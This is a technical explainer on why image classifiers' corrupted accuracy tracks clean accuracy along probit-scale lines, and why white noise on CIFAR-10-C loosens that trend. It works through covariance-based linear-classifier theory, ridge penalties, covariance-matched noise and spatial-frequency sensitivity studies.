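A model that guesses at random gets 10% on CIFAR-10, and a trained model seldom does much worse, but a probit line can predict accuracy well below 10%. If the line for a harsh corruption has a slope of 0.8 and an intercept of −2, it predicts 25% for a model with 95% clean accuracy but under 6% for a model with 70%. The weaker model would probably get about 10% instead, so the points would level off at the left of the plot and a single straight line would fit them badly.

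Taori and colleagues found a bend of this kind on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 had misclassified them. Models with lower clean accuracy than the ResNet-50 scored close to chance. Above that level, each extra point of clean accuracy came with at least eight points on ImageNet-A. They fitted a separate line to each side of the bend. This bend came from how the photographs were chosen, so it shows only how a floor affects a plot, not that noise has the same effect.

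Random guessing gets 10% accuracy on noisy images, and this floor could explain a flat or bent trend among weak models. It can't explain why strong models with equal clean accuracy differ on those images, because a floor narrows the gaps between low scores. If random guessing got 0%, the worst networks in the group with 92% to 95% clean accuracy might well score even lower, which would widen the spread.

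The strongest noise might also destroy the picture. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that steer the internal representations of image models, leaves out ImageNet-C at severity 5 because the damage often hides the object. In its tests of CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, accuracy visibly fell starting at severity 3 for Gaussian noise and severity 4 for shot noise.

But enough of the picture survives for some models to recognize it. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) trained Inception v3, a convolutional network, on images with added Gaussian noise. It correctly classified 57% of ImageNet pictures under Gaussian noise at severity 5. Missing information is therefore not the main reason when ordinary networks score far below 57%.

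Severity still matters for R². At a severity of zero, corrupted accuracy is clean accuracy and the fit is perfect, so any corruption will give a close fit if it is weak enough. As a corruption gets stronger, models' accuracies can differ more. In the same paper, an ordinary network and a noise-trained one were 4 points apart on CIFAR-10-C images with the mildest loss of contrast and 66 points apart with the harshest. An R² for "Gaussian noise" therefore means little without a severity.

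Pooling all five severities in one plot would be a mistake, because each model would appear five times, with one clean accuracy and five different noisy accuracies. If the severities had parallel lines 0.35 probit units apart, each with an R² of 0.91, a single line through all the points would have an R² of 0.29. Averaging each model's accuracy over severities, as Taori and colleagues did, avoids this, though it mixes mild noise with harsh noise. Kim and colleagues used only severity 5, so pooling isn't the reason for their weak fits.

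### Which models are in the plot

Mixing groups of models can have the same effect as mixing severities. Two equally large families of networks might have the same range of clean accuracy, with each close to its own line (R² of 0.91). If the lines are 0.7 probit units apart, which could mean 19% against 43% accuracy on noisy images, R² for the two families together is 0.44. R² for white noise on CIFAR-10 is also 0.44, but whether the models there fall into families like this is conjecture.

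Separate lines do occur on iWildCam-WILDS, where the task is to identify animals in photographs from automatic cameras. Networks first trained on ImageNet followed a different line from networks trained from scratch, and Miller and colleagues fitted the two groups separately.

For Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10-C, Kim and colleagues tested one possible dividing line, the type of normalisation. Batch normalisation layers rescale a network's internal features using averages stored during training. Layer normalisation computes its averages afresh from each image, and some networks have no normalisation at all. The paper's table and its introduction disagree about which R² belongs to accuracy and which to agreement, so both readings are given here:

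| Normalisation | R² for accuracy, as in the table | R² for accuracy, if the columns are swapped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Batch | 0.18 | 0.39 |
| None | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Layer | 0.56 | 0.86 |

Batch-normalised networks have the loosest fit under either interpretation. So R² depends a lot on which networks are chosen, even with the same kind of noise. Range restriction could again explain some of the difference, if the three groups differ in how widely their clean accuracies are spread.

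The published values for Gaussian noise also conflict less than they seem to. If the slope and the misses stayed the same, cutting the spread of clean accuracies by a tenth would lower Miller and colleagues' value from 0.44 to 0.39, and roughly halving the spread would lower it to 0.18. Severity and network type probably differ between the two studies too, so the gap between 0.44 and 0.39 is hard to interpret.

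Models trained on noise are a more extreme case. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) compares ordinary and noise-trained versions of two networks. It reports their average accuracy on ImageNet-C with and without the three noises, from which the average on noise alone follows, to within about half a point:

| Network | Clean | Noise corruptions | Other corruptions |
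| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.1% | about 27% | 42.3% |
| ResNet-50, noise-trained | 76.0% | about 65% | 47.7% |
| DenseNet-121, ordinary | 74.4% | about 35% | 44.0% |
| DenseNet-121, noise-trained | 74.3% | about 64% | 46.8% |

The two ResNet-50s are 0.1 points apart on clean images and about 38 points apart on noise. A few such models would make a tight trend loose. Taori and colleagues avoided this by fitting their lines only to the 78 models without special training for robustness. The CIFAR-10 networks in the studies by Miller and Kim are mostly standard designs with ordinary training, so noise-trained models are unlikely to explain the loose fit there. The ordinary networks in the table also rank differently on clean and noisy images, since the DenseNet is less accurate on clean images but more accurate on noise.

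This doesn't make the looseness an artefact of measurement. If one family of networks is much more accurate on noisy images than another with the same clean accuracy, then clean accuracy is a poor guide to noisy accuracy, and knowing the family helps explain why.

### Image storage

The way the benchmark stores its images affects results on noise. Ford and colleagues compared the JPEG files that Hendrycks and Dietterich released with noisy images they computed in memory and never compressed. Under the strongest Gaussian noise, their noise-trained Inception v3 got 57% accuracy on the in-memory images but only 10% on the released files, though people can hardly see the difference between the two versions.

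Compression lowered the noise-trained network's accuracy from 67.5% to 40.3%, averaged over the five severities of Gaussian noise, but lowered an ordinary Inception v3's only from 40.3% to 36.6%. The gap between the two networks shrank from 27 points to 4, so in this pair compression hid most of a real difference. This effect has been tested only on these two networks, and how much compression changes R² across many ordinary models is conjecture.

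It can't explain the loose fit on CIFAR-10-C in any case, because those images come in an uncompressed format.

### Why are the fits tighter on ImageNet-C?

Several of the effects above could contribute to the tighter fits that Miller and colleagues saw on ImageNet-C, but these explanations are conjecture.

Range restriction is perhaps the most likely explanation for the looser fit on CIFAR-10-C. ImageNet networks tend to differ more in clean accuracy than CIFAR-10 networks do. GoogLeNet (69.8%) and Inception-ResNet-v2 (80.2%) are 0.33 probit units apart, while CIFAR-10 networks with 92% and 95% accuracy are only 0.24 apart. The low-accuracy models in the ImageNet collection widen the range further. If models fell equally far from the fitted line on both benchmarks, this wider range would make R² higher on ImageNet-C.

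Chance accuracy is also lower on ImageNet-C, at 0.1% for 1,000 classes, so a weak model can fall much further before its score levels off. JPEG compression may even out some differences between models, as it did for the two Inception networks, though ordinary networks seem to lose only a few points to it.

Image size may itself affect the correlation. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), an earlier version of the ImageNet-C paper, Hendrycks and Dietterich reported that results on corrupted 32-pixel images don't predict robustness on larger ones. If so, there is little reason to expect the same R² on both benchmarks.

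Kim and colleagues found an R² of at most 0.4 for shot noise on ImageNet-C, which is compatible with many other ImageNet-C trends being tighter than their CIFAR-10-C counterparts. They chose shot noise because it was one of the four weakest trends among all the shifts they tested, and they used only the highest severity, at which their networks averaged about 20% accuracy over the ImageNet-C corruptions. A fair comparison of the two benchmarks would use models with the same spread of clean accuracy in probit units, test them one severity at a time, and report the size of the residuals along with R².

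## Why does adding white noise break the linear trend even for a linear classifier?

Measurement error explains too little of the scatter, so something about the noise itself must separate models with equal clean accuracy. One candidate is how noise changes the covariance of the data, and linear classifiers are enough to show the effect. Miller and colleagues set up an artificial problem in which the accuracy of any linear classifier has an exact formula. In that problem, linear classifiers stay on one line when a shift multiplies the whole covariance by a constant. White noise instead adds the same variance in every direction, which harms some classifiers far more than others.

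### A formula for accuracy

The problem has two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Each input x is a list of d numbers, called features (for an image, these could be the pixel values). Inputs from class +1 scatter around a mean μ and inputs from class −1 around −μ. Both clouds are Gaussian and have the same covariance matrix Σ:

x | y ~ N(yμ, Σ).

A linear classifier has a list θ of weights, one for each feature. It computes the weighted sum θᵀx and answers +1 if the sum is positive and −1 if it is negative, so it is right whenever y · θᵀx is positive.

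A weighted sum of Gaussian features is itself Gaussian. Here y · θᵀx has mean θᵀμ and variance θᵀΣθ, and the chance that it is above zero is

accuracy = Φ( θᵀμ / √(θᵀΣθ) ).

Taking the probit of both sides removes Φ:

Φ⁻¹(accuracy) = θᵀμ / √(θᵀΣθ).

The probit of accuracy is therefore a signal-to-noise ratio. The numerator is how far the class mean lies on the correct side of the decision threshold, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the class, both measured in the classifier's weighted sum. Doubling every weight doubles both, so the ratio and the classifier's predictions stay the same.

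### Shifts that keep classifiers on a line

Suppose a shift multiplies the mean by α and the covariance by c. The top of the ratio grows by a factor of α and the bottom by √c, so

Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = (α/√c) · Φ⁻¹(clean accuracy).

The slope doesn't depend on the weights, so every linear classifier lies exactly on this line, whichever features it uses. This holds for any Σ and any number of features.

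Real shifts are unlikely to be so tidy, and Theorem 1 of Miller and colleagues allows for some disorder. It starts from data with equal, uncorrelated variances, Σ = σ²I, where I is the identity matrix. The shift changes the mean and the standard deviation to

μ′ = αμ + βΔ and σ′ = γσ,

where Δ is a random direction of length 1, and β sets how far the mean moves along it. With the new values in the formula, the probit of shifted accuracy is

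(α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(clean accuracy) + (β/γσ) · θᵀΔ/‖θ‖,

where ‖θ‖ is the length of θ. The first term is the line. The second is the deviation from it, and it depends on how well the classifier's direction happens to line up with Δ. In high dimensions two unrelated directions are almost always close to perpendicular, and the typical size of θᵀΔ/‖θ‖ is 1/√d. Theorem 1 turns this into a guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ,

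| Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) − (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(clean accuracy) | ≤ (β/γσ) · √(2 log(2/δ) / d).

Miller and colleagues simulated this with d = 100,000, α = 0.7, β = 0.5, γ = 1 and σ of about 0.032. The typical deviation is then 0.05 probit units, and the bound at 95% confidence is 0.14. A bound that covers 1,000 classifiers at once is only 0.23. If d, the number of features, were 100 instead, the typical deviation would be 1.6, and there would be no visible line. The simulated logistic and ridge regressions (two standard ways to fit linear weights) followed the predicted trend. Nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests did too, although they aren't linear and the theorem doesn't cover them.

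The theorem requires θ to be independent of Δ. An adversary who knows a classifier's weights can choose Δ to point against them. In the simulation, an alignment of only 0.03, about ten times the typical chance value, moved the targeted classifier well off the line. Extra training data that resembles the shifted data also breaks the independence, but in the classifier's favour.

The model's line passes through the origin, so a classifier with 50% clean accuracy also gets 50% after the shift. The lines fitted to real results for CIFAR-10.1 and fog instead have intercepts slightly below −0.2. They may differ from the model partly because 50% is chance accuracy with two classes but well above chance with ten.

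### What white noise changes

White noise with variance s² leaves the mean alone and changes the covariance from Σ to Σ + s²I. The probit of noisy accuracy is then

θᵀμ / √(θᵀΣθ + s²‖θ‖²) = Φ⁻¹(clean accuracy) / √(1 + s²/v), where v = θᵀΣθ / ‖θ‖².

The quantity v is the variance of the clean data along the direction of the classifier's weights. The noise hardly matters when v is large compared with s², but it obscures the signal when v is small, no matter how reliable that signal was on clean data.

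All linear classifiers share one line only if v is the same for every θ. If θ points along an eigenvector of the covariance matrix Σ (a direction that Σ only stretches), then v equals the variance λ in that direction, and the classifier lies on a line of slope 1/√(1 + s²/λ). Different values of λ give different slopes, so the classifiers can share a line only if all the variances are equal, which means that Σ is a multiple of the identity. In that case, adding white noise only rescales the covariance.

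### An example with two features

Let μ = (1, 0.1), and let the two features be uncorrelated with variances 1 and 0.01. The second feature's signal and standard deviation are both ten times smaller than the first's, so the two features are equally useful on clean data. A classifier with weights (1, 0), which uses only the first feature, has a probit of 1/1 = 1, and one with weights (0, 1) has a probit of 0.1/0.1 = 1. Both classifiers have an accuracy of 84.1%.

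Adding white noise with variance 0.25 raises the first feature's variance from 1 to 1.25, a 25% increase, and the second's from 0.01 to 0.26, which is 26 times its old value. The probits become 1/√1.25 = 0.894 and 0.1/√0.26 = 0.196, which correspond to accuracies of 81.4% and 57.8%.

Covariance-matched noise adds a quarter to each variance instead, so that the covariance becomes 1.25Σ. It leaves both classifiers at 81.4%.

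| Weights | Clean | White noise | Covariance-matched noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0) | 84.1% | 81.4% | 81.4% |
| (0, 1) | 84.1% | 57.8% | 81.4% |
| (1, 0.48) | 85.2% | 82.0% | 82.5% |
| (1, 5.05) | 91.0% | 70.4% | 88.5% |
| (1, 10) | 92.1% | 64.9% | 89.7% |

The best possible classifier for the clean data has weights proportional to Σ⁻¹μ, which gives (1, 10), and it reaches 92.1% accuracy. The large weight on the second feature makes up for that feature's small scale, but it also multiplies the noise. Under white noise this classifier falls to 64.9%, well below the classifier that ignores the second feature. Under covariance-matched noise it keeps its lead, at 89.7%.

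So white noise can reverse the trend among some classifiers as well as scatter the points. For the last three classifiers in the table, noisy accuracy falls as clean accuracy rises.

### Why a penalty on large weights helps

The weights (1, 0.48) and (1, 5.05) come from ridge regression, which fits a linear model with an ℓ2 penalty, λ‖θ‖², on large weights. Given plenty of training data, ridge regression on this problem produces weights proportional to (Σ + λI)⁻¹μ. The best classifier for data with white noise of variance s² has weights proportional to (Σ + s²I)⁻¹μ. The two expressions match when λ = s², so ridge regression with λ = 0.25 gives the best classifier for noise of variance 0.25, even when trained only on clean data.

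That classifier is (1, 0.48). It reaches 82.0% accuracy on noisy data but loses seven points of clean accuracy. A much weaker penalty, λ = 0.01, gives (1, 5.05), which loses about one point of clean accuracy and gains more than five points on noisy data. Someone who tuned the penalty for clean accuracy alone would choose λ = 0 and get the worst noisy accuracy of the three.

Miller and colleagues simulated the same effect with 500 features, of which 490 had a variance of 1/2 and ten had a variance of 1/200. They trained the classifiers on 100 to 2,000 examples and varied the strength of the penalty. The linear trend disappeared, and the logistic and ridge regressions that did well under noise had stronger ℓ2 penalties.

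Logistic regressions with an ℓ1 penalty, which limits the sum of the absolute weights, did not do well on noisy images. A classifier can keep that sum small and still concentrate its weight on a few features. For a given sum, concentrating the weight increases ‖θ‖², and white noise adds variance to the classifier's output in proportion to ‖θ‖².

The mean in this simulation is a random vector of length 1, so each feature carries about the same signal on average, but the signal is much clearer in the ten low-variance features. By the formula, a classifier with ideal weights on only those ten would reach about 98% accuracy on clean data, compared with 92% for one with ideal weights on the other 490.

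How far each classifier's accuracy would fall depends on the variance of the added noise, which Miller and colleagues report inconsistently. They describe it as tr(Σ)/d, the average variance per feature, which comes to 0.49, but they list it as 1/8 in their simulation settings. The trend breaks with either value. With 1/8, accuracy drops to about 65% for the classifier on ten features and 89% for the other. With 0.49, it drops to about 58% and 84%.

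### The test on CIFAR-10

If the trend breaks because the noise covariance doesn't match the data covariance, then adding noise with the same covariance as the images should restore it for real images. Miller and colleagues made covariance-matched noise to test this. Nearby pixels in photographs tend to have similar values, so this noise forms soft coloured blotches instead of grain.

Changing the noise raised R² from 0.44 to 0.93, as predicted. This is the strongest evidence for the covariance explanation, because the theory included a specific change to the noise that should help.

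There is a small gap between the theory and the test. In the theory, Σ is the spread within one class, whereas the covariance of the whole dataset also includes the differences between classes. With two classes, the covariance of the whole dataset is Σ + μμᵀ. If the noise has c times that covariance, a classifier with clean probit p gets a noisy probit of

p / √(1 + c + cp²).

This still depends on p alone, so classifiers with equal clean accuracy stay equal under noise. They now lie on a curve that flattens towards the right, rather than on a straight line. The curvature therefore doesn't change how models rank, though it could slightly lower the R² of a straight-line fit.

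### When trends survive a change of covariance

Miller and colleagues considered every possible θ, but training produces only some of these, and a trend only has to hold among the models people train. In *Monotonic Risk Relationships under Distribution Shifts for Regularized Risk Minimization*, LeJeune, Liu and Heckel (2022) studied linear models trained with a ridge penalty, in the limit where the numbers of features and training examples grow in proportion. They asked when error on shifted data always rises with error on clean data, whether or not the relation is a straight line.

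In their setting the inputs are Gaussian with mean zero, and a fixed rule labels each input by the sign of a weighted sum with true weights β*. The main theorem assumes that the training data have equal variance in every direction in which they vary at all. Then the clean error rate R determines the shifted error rate R′:

sec²(πR′) = m(k/g) · (sec²(πR) − 1) + m,

where sec is 1/cos. The numbers k, g and m describe the shift. The first, k, is the average variance of the shifted data over all the directions present in training, relative to the variance there in training. The second, g, is the same ratio along the part of β* that the training data could reveal. The third, m, is 1 unless the true rule also depends on directions that vary only in the shifted data, and then it is larger.

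If m is 1, the relation simplifies to tan(πR′) = √(k/g) · tan(πR). For example, if k/g = 2, a model with 10% clean error has 13.7% shifted error. Plotting log tan(πR′) against log tan(πR) gives a straight line, and this transform is close to a probit of twice the error rate. The relation holds for any training loss, amount of label noise, number of examples or ridge penalty strength. With an ℓ1 penalty, it holds only if k equals g.

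These shifts differ from image noise in one respect. LeJeune and colleagues treat a shifted input as a new example that the rule labels afresh, whereas a noisy photograph of a frog keeps the label of the clean photograph. Redoing the calculation with fixed labels gives

cos(πR′) = cos(πR) / √(1 + s²/v),

with the same v as before. If the training data have equal variance in every direction they occupy, v is the same for all the ridge-trained models, because the ridge penalty removes any weight outside those directions. White noise then leaves the trend intact.

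For data with unequal variances, LeJeune and colleagues proved a more general condition, which is that a ratio computed from the two covariances has to be the same at every effective strength of the ridge penalty. White noise usually violates this condition. Suppose half the features have variance 1, half have variance 0.01, the true weights are random, and the noise has variance 0.25. If each noisy input gets a fresh label, as in their setting, the ratio is 9.1 for a very weak penalty and 1.2 for a very strong one. The penalty controls how much weight goes to low-variance features, and under white noise that weight affects how accuracy on noisy data relates to accuracy on clean data.

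LeJeune and colleagues also compared their curves with real networks. They trained several networks to tell odd from even handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset. At several stages of training, they tested the networks on digits from old Swedish church records. Most networks fitted a curve of the predicted form, but each had its own curve, and no such curve fitted a ResNet-50 well. If networks with different internal features follow different curves, a plot that mixes them can show a weak trend even when each type of network follows its own curve closely.

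Another theory found cases in which white noise leaves an exact line. In *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression*, Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington (2021) studied models that predict a number, with squared error in place of accuracy. They began with ordinary least squares, which fits a linear model without a penalty. If there are n training examples, d features (with n well above d) and label noise of variance σ², the expected test error is

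σ² · d/(n − d − 1) · average of (rᵢ/λᵢ),

where λᵢ is the variance of the training data in direction i and rᵢ is the variance of the test data in the same direction. White noise makes rᵢ/λᵢ equal to 1 + s²/λᵢ. With the same mix of variances as above, it multiplies the error by 13.6, whereas covariance-matched noise multiplies it by 1.25.

But neither factor depends on n. Models that differ only in how much data they trained on therefore lie exactly on a straight line under white noise, though a steep one. (If the labels stay with the clean inputs, noise also adds a constant to every model's error, which moves the line up but keeps it straight.)

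Tripuraneni and colleagues proved a similar result for random feature models, which are networks with one hidden layer whose first-layer weights are random and fixed. If such a model has more hidden units than training examples and no ridge penalty, its error on shifted data is an exact linear function of its error on clean data as the number of hidden units changes. This holds for any change of covariance that meets their technical conditions. With fewer hidden units than training examples, the relation is far from linear.

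So white noise breaks the trend when models differ in how much they rely on low-variance features, which probably varies a lot across architectures, regularisation settings and training methods. Models that differ only in training set size or width can stay on a line.

### Similar mistakes

A third approach doesn't assume Gaussian data or linear classifiers. In *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, Mania and Sra (2020) started from the observation that image classifiers tend to get the same images right. They compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs. In every pair, the less accurate model was right while the more accurate one was wrong on less than 9% of images, and in 76% of pairs this happened on less than 5%.

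Any three models must lie close to a line if they make similar mistakes and the shift doesn't greatly change the frequency of certain events, such as "models A and B are right and model C is wrong". Similar mistakes alone don't guarantee this. For the shift from ImageNet to ImageNet-V2, Mania and Sra found that the new frequency of every such event was at least 0.69 times the old one minus 0.005 and at most 1.38 times the old one plus 0.008. For three models with 60%, 70% and 80% clean accuracy, these limits keep the middle model within 5.5 points of the line through the other two if each model gets right everything that the weaker ones do. If the three make mistakes independently, a shift within the same limits can put the middle model 16 points off the line.

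The two-feature example shows how white noise violates the second condition. On clean data, the share of cases where the classifier (1, 0) is right and the better classifier (1, 10) is wrong is only 2.7%, so the two are quite similar. The limits measured for ImageNet-V2 would allow that share to rise to about 5%. Covariance-matched noise raises it to 3.4%, but white noise raises it to about 26%.

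Mania and Sra tested their conditions on ImageNet-V2 and CIFAR-10.1, both natural shifts. The conditions are too strict to explain much about CIFAR-10.1, where the frequencies of rare events change so much that the guarantee becomes weak. The models still lie almost perfectly on a line, so a shift that fails the conditions doesn't necessarily break the trend. The conditions also don't explain why models make similar mistakes.

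### From linear classifiers to networks

Most models in the CIFAR-10 experiment were neural networks, which aren't linear in the pixels, but their response to weak noise on a given image is approximately linear. Consider the difference between a network's score for the correct class and its score for the highest-scoring wrong class, and let g be the gradient of that difference with respect to the pixels. White noise changes the difference with variance s²‖g‖², and covariance-matched noise changes it with variance proportional to gᵀΣg. These are the same formulas as for a linear classifier, with g in place of θ.

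The next step of the argument doesn't carry over. In a linear classifier, θᵀΣθ also determines clean accuracy, which is why classifiers with equal clean accuracy suffer equally from matched noise. A network's gradient differs from image to image, and nothing ties its clean accuracy to gᵀΣg. The R² of 0.93 is therefore a finding that the theory suggested, but the theory doesn't imply it for networks. (The last layer of a network is usually a linear classifier, so the covariance condition might apply more directly to the features that enter that layer.)

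Baek and colleagues found another pattern that a theory of linear classifiers would have to explain. Neural networks, linear models, random forests and other classical methods all follow the same line relating accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images to accuracy on foggy ones. Agreement, the rate at which two models of the same kind make the same predictions, follows that line only for neural networks.

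The linear theory predicts that shot and impulse noise also break the linear trend, even though they aren't Gaussian. A linear classifier on CIFAR-10 images adds up 3,072 weighted values. Unless a few weights dominate, the sum of so many independent disturbances is nearly Gaussian whatever their individual distributions, and only their variances matter. Shot noise varies with brightness, but averaged over many images it is close to white noise. Impulse noise with fraction p scales the class means by 1 − p, which is harmless by itself, but it also adds independent disturbances with a variance of p/4 at mid-grey.

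For networks, the shape of the noise distribution evidently matters too. In the tests on Tamil handwriting, ConvNeXt scored about 74 points lower under impulse noise than under Gaussian noise. The two noises may not have been equally strong, but a gap that large is hard to explain by a difference in variance alone.

Fog looks like a more serious problem for the covariance explanation. Its random clouds also change the covariance, and their covariance need not match that of the photographs, yet R² for fog is 0.990.

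If fog's cloud pattern adds a covariance F, a linear classifier's probit falls by a factor of √(1 + θᵀFθ/θᵀΣθ). (Fog also lowers contrast, but this shrinks the signal and the spread equally, so it cancels out.) The trend survives if θᵀFθ/θᵀΣθ is about the same for all the classifiers in the plot, or small for all of them. This is a weaker requirement than F being proportional to Σ. Clouds vary smoothly across the image, and most of the variance in photographs is also in smooth, large-scale patterns. Fog therefore adds most of its variance to patterns that already vary a lot between images, while white noise adds much of its variance to patterns that vary little.

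This account of fog is plausible, but it is conjecture until someone measures the ratio for real models. Miller and colleagues wrote that a full theory would explain what separates fog, CIFAR-10.2 and CINIC-10 from Gaussian noise, and they left that to future work.

Noise with the covariance of photographs differs from white noise in two ways, either of which could have tightened the fit. Its covariance is proportional to that of the data, and it has very little fine grain. Fog also has little fine grain but isn't built to match the data, and its R² is higher than that of the matched noise. This suggests that the absence of fine grain may matter more than an exact match, although fog also lowers contrast, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fine grain.

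## Which spatial frequencies do networks rely on, and how does noise expose the differences?

According to the covariance argument, white noise most harms classifiers that depend on directions in which images vary little. In photographs, those directions are patterns of fine detail. Spatial frequency measures how fine a pattern is, and researchers can use it to test the argument on neural networks as well as linear classifiers.

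### Waves, power and noise

A sum of wave patterns can reproduce any image exactly. Each wave is a set of smooth light and dark stripes across the whole image. Its spatial frequency is the number of cycles (one light stripe plus one dark one) that fit across the image. Low frequencies make up large shapes and gradual shading, and high frequencies make up edges, texture and grain. In an image 32 pixels wide, the finest vertical stripes are one pixel wide, so 16 cycles fit across it.

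The Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of striped waves. It gives each wave an amplitude, which is how strong the stripes are, and a phase, which is where they sit in the frame. Power is the square of the amplitude, and a power spectrum shows the average power at each frequency.

Photographs have most of their power at low frequencies. *Testing predictions of representation cost theory with CNNs* (Godfrey, Bishoff and colleagues, 2022) describes the power at frequency f as proportional to 1/f^α, with α about 1. That is the usual value for amplitude, while α for power is usually closer to 2. White noise has the same expected power at every frequency, so it overwhelms fine detail first.

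For example, take an idealised set of 32-by-32 pictures whose power is proportional to 1/f² and whose pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.2 within each picture. Then add Gaussian noise with σ = 0.10, the strongest in CIFAR-10-C:

| Cycles across the picture | Image power ÷ noise power |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | about 200 |
| 4 | about 12 |
| 8 | about 3 |
| 16 | about 0.8 |

The noise raises the variance of the coarsest waves by half a percent, and more than doubles the variance of waves with 16 cycles.

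### Covariance in terms of waves

This restates the covariance argument. If image statistics are the same everywhere in the frame, so that the covariance of two pixels depends only on the offset between them, and the frame wraps round at its edges, then two different waves can't be correlated. Shifting every image by the same amount would change the phase of one wave relative to the other, and so change any correlation between them. But shifting the images doesn't change their statistics, so the correlation must be zero. The waves are therefore eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, and the power spectrum lists the variance along each one.

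For a linear classifier, the harm from white noise depends on v, the variance of clean images along the direction of the classifier's weights. In terms of waves,

v = sum over all frequencies f of w(f) · S(f),

where S(f) is the images' power at frequency f and w(f) is the share of the classifier's squared weights at that frequency. A classifier with much of its weight on fine detail has a small v, so white noise hurts it badly.

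Real photographs meet the two conditions only roughly. The sky is usually at the top, photographers tend to put objects in the middle, and the left edge of a picture doesn't continue from the right edge. So the waves are only approximately uncorrelated.

### Adding one wave at a time

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, measured how networks respond to each frequency with a method they called the Fourier heat map. It works as follows:

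1. Choose a wave U with a given frequency and direction, scaled so that the squares of its pixel values sum to 1.
2. Add it to each test image X at a fixed strength c, giving X + r·c·U. Here r is +1 or −1 at random, and each colour gets its own r.
3. Classify the altered images and record the error rate.
4. Colour one point on a map according to that error rate, with low frequencies in the centre and high frequencies further out.
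5. Repeat for every other wave.

The CIFAR-10 tests used c = 4 and 1,000 test images. A wave of this size changes a typical pixel value by 4/32, or 0.125, which is slightly more than the strongest Gaussian noise in CIFAR-10-C, but all the change is at one frequency. The ImageNet tests used c = 15.7 and the whole validation set, but covered only the central 63 by 63 square of low frequencies.

Networks with ordinary training made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies on both datasets. Some single waves cut a ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy below 30%. We would expect low error at the lowest frequencies from the covariance argument, because a wave of fixed strength is small compared with the variation photographs already have there.

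Yin and colleagues made the same maps for networks trained on images with added Gaussian noise, and for a CIFAR-10 network trained adversarially, on images that an attack algorithm alters to cause errors. Both kinds of training greatly reduced errors at high frequencies but increased them at the lowest. When the team added noise containing only the lowest few frequencies, the ordinary CIFAR-10 network made less than half as many errors as either the noise-trained or the adversarially trained one.

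They also trained and tested ResNet-50s on heavily filtered ImageNet pictures. Accuracy was still above 30% on pictures with only low frequencies left, which looked like blobs of colour. With only high frequencies left, it reached 50%, even though people can hardly see anything in them. Coarse and fine detail therefore both carry a lot of information about the class, and a network could reach the same clean accuracy by using different mixtures of the two.

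### The trade-off between noise and fog

The maps suggest why some training methods help with one corruption and hurt with another. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, averaged over the five severities, for a Wide ResNet trained in four ways. AutoAugment is a mixture of image transformations that an algorithm selected to raise clean accuracy. Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast changes because the benchmark also includes them.

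| Corruption | Ordinary | Gaussian noise | Adversarial | AutoAugment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shot noise | 68% | 92% | 83% | 78% |
| Impulse noise | 54% | 83% | 69% | 86% |
| Frosted-glass blur | 57% | 80% | 80% | 76% |
| Gaussian blur | 73% | 79% | 82% | 88% |
| Brightness | 95% | 92% | 87% | 96% |
| Fog | 90% | 72% | 73% | 95% |
| Contrast | 82% | 57% | 77% | 95% |
| Average of all corruptions | 77% | 83% | 81% | 86% |

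Training with Gaussian noise raises accuracy on shot noise by 24 points but lowers it by 18 on fog and 25 on contrast. To see whether frequency was responsible, researchers subtracted each clean image from its corrupted version and measured how much of the difference was at high frequencies. Both this training and adversarial training mostly helped when that share was large and hurt when it was small.

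A more direct test put a filter in front of the network. A low-pass filter, which removes fine detail, improved accuracy on noise and blur and reduced it on fog and contrast, much as noise training did. A high-pass filter reduced accuracy on every corruption, most of all on high-frequency ones. Filtering changes little except which frequencies reach the network, so this test is better evidence for the frequency explanation than the comparison of training methods.

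The loss of accuracy on fog and contrast also appears on larger images. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, trained ResNet-50s on 25 ImageNet classes and tested them at corruption severity 2. Gaussian noise training cut accuracy on fog from 44.6% to 35.0% and on contrast from 40.9% to 27.1%. Adversarial training lowered them more, to 13.7% and 18.5%. Noise training also cut accuracy on defocus blur from 59.2% to 38.8%, so its benefit for blur on CIFAR-10 doesn't seem to generalize.

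### Equal clean accuracy, different use of detail

Krishnamachari and colleagues also tested their networks on images with the fine detail removed. They kept only the spatial frequencies below a cutoff, so a smaller cutoff leaves fewer frequencies. Three of the ResNet-50s have nearly the same clean accuracy. The first had ordinary training, the second had a penalty on sensitivity to medium and high frequencies, and the third was trained on images with Gaussian noise.

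| Training | Clean | Cutoff 37 | Cutoff 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 84.6% | 77.2% | 54.2% |
| Frequency penalty | 84.4% | 83.0% | 67.8% |
| Gaussian noise | 84.8% | 74.6% | 36.7% |

A difference of 0.4 points on clean images conceals a difference of 31 points on heavily filtered ones. The design and the data are the same, so clean accuracy clearly doesn't determine how much a network needs fine detail. (On CIFAR-10 the same penalty lowered clean accuracy from 94.9% to 87.1%, which suggests that small pictures are harder to classify without fine detail.)

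The noise-trained network did worst on filtered pictures, so noise training may not teach a network to ignore fine detail. Filtering removes detail, while noise is added to it, so a network may need edges and texture and still have learned to recognise them through noise, for example by averaging over many pixels. The scatter on noisy images depends on how much random changes to fine detail disturb a network's scores, which accuracy on filtered pictures measures only indirectly.

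The gradient of the network's loss with respect to the pixels is a closer measure, at least for weak noise. Krishnamachari and colleagues took the Fourier transform of this gradient and measured the share of its power at each frequency. This share corresponds to w(f) in the formula for v, with the gradient replacing a linear classifier's weights. It leaves out the gradient's total size, so the same noise can still disturb two networks with identical shares by different amounts.

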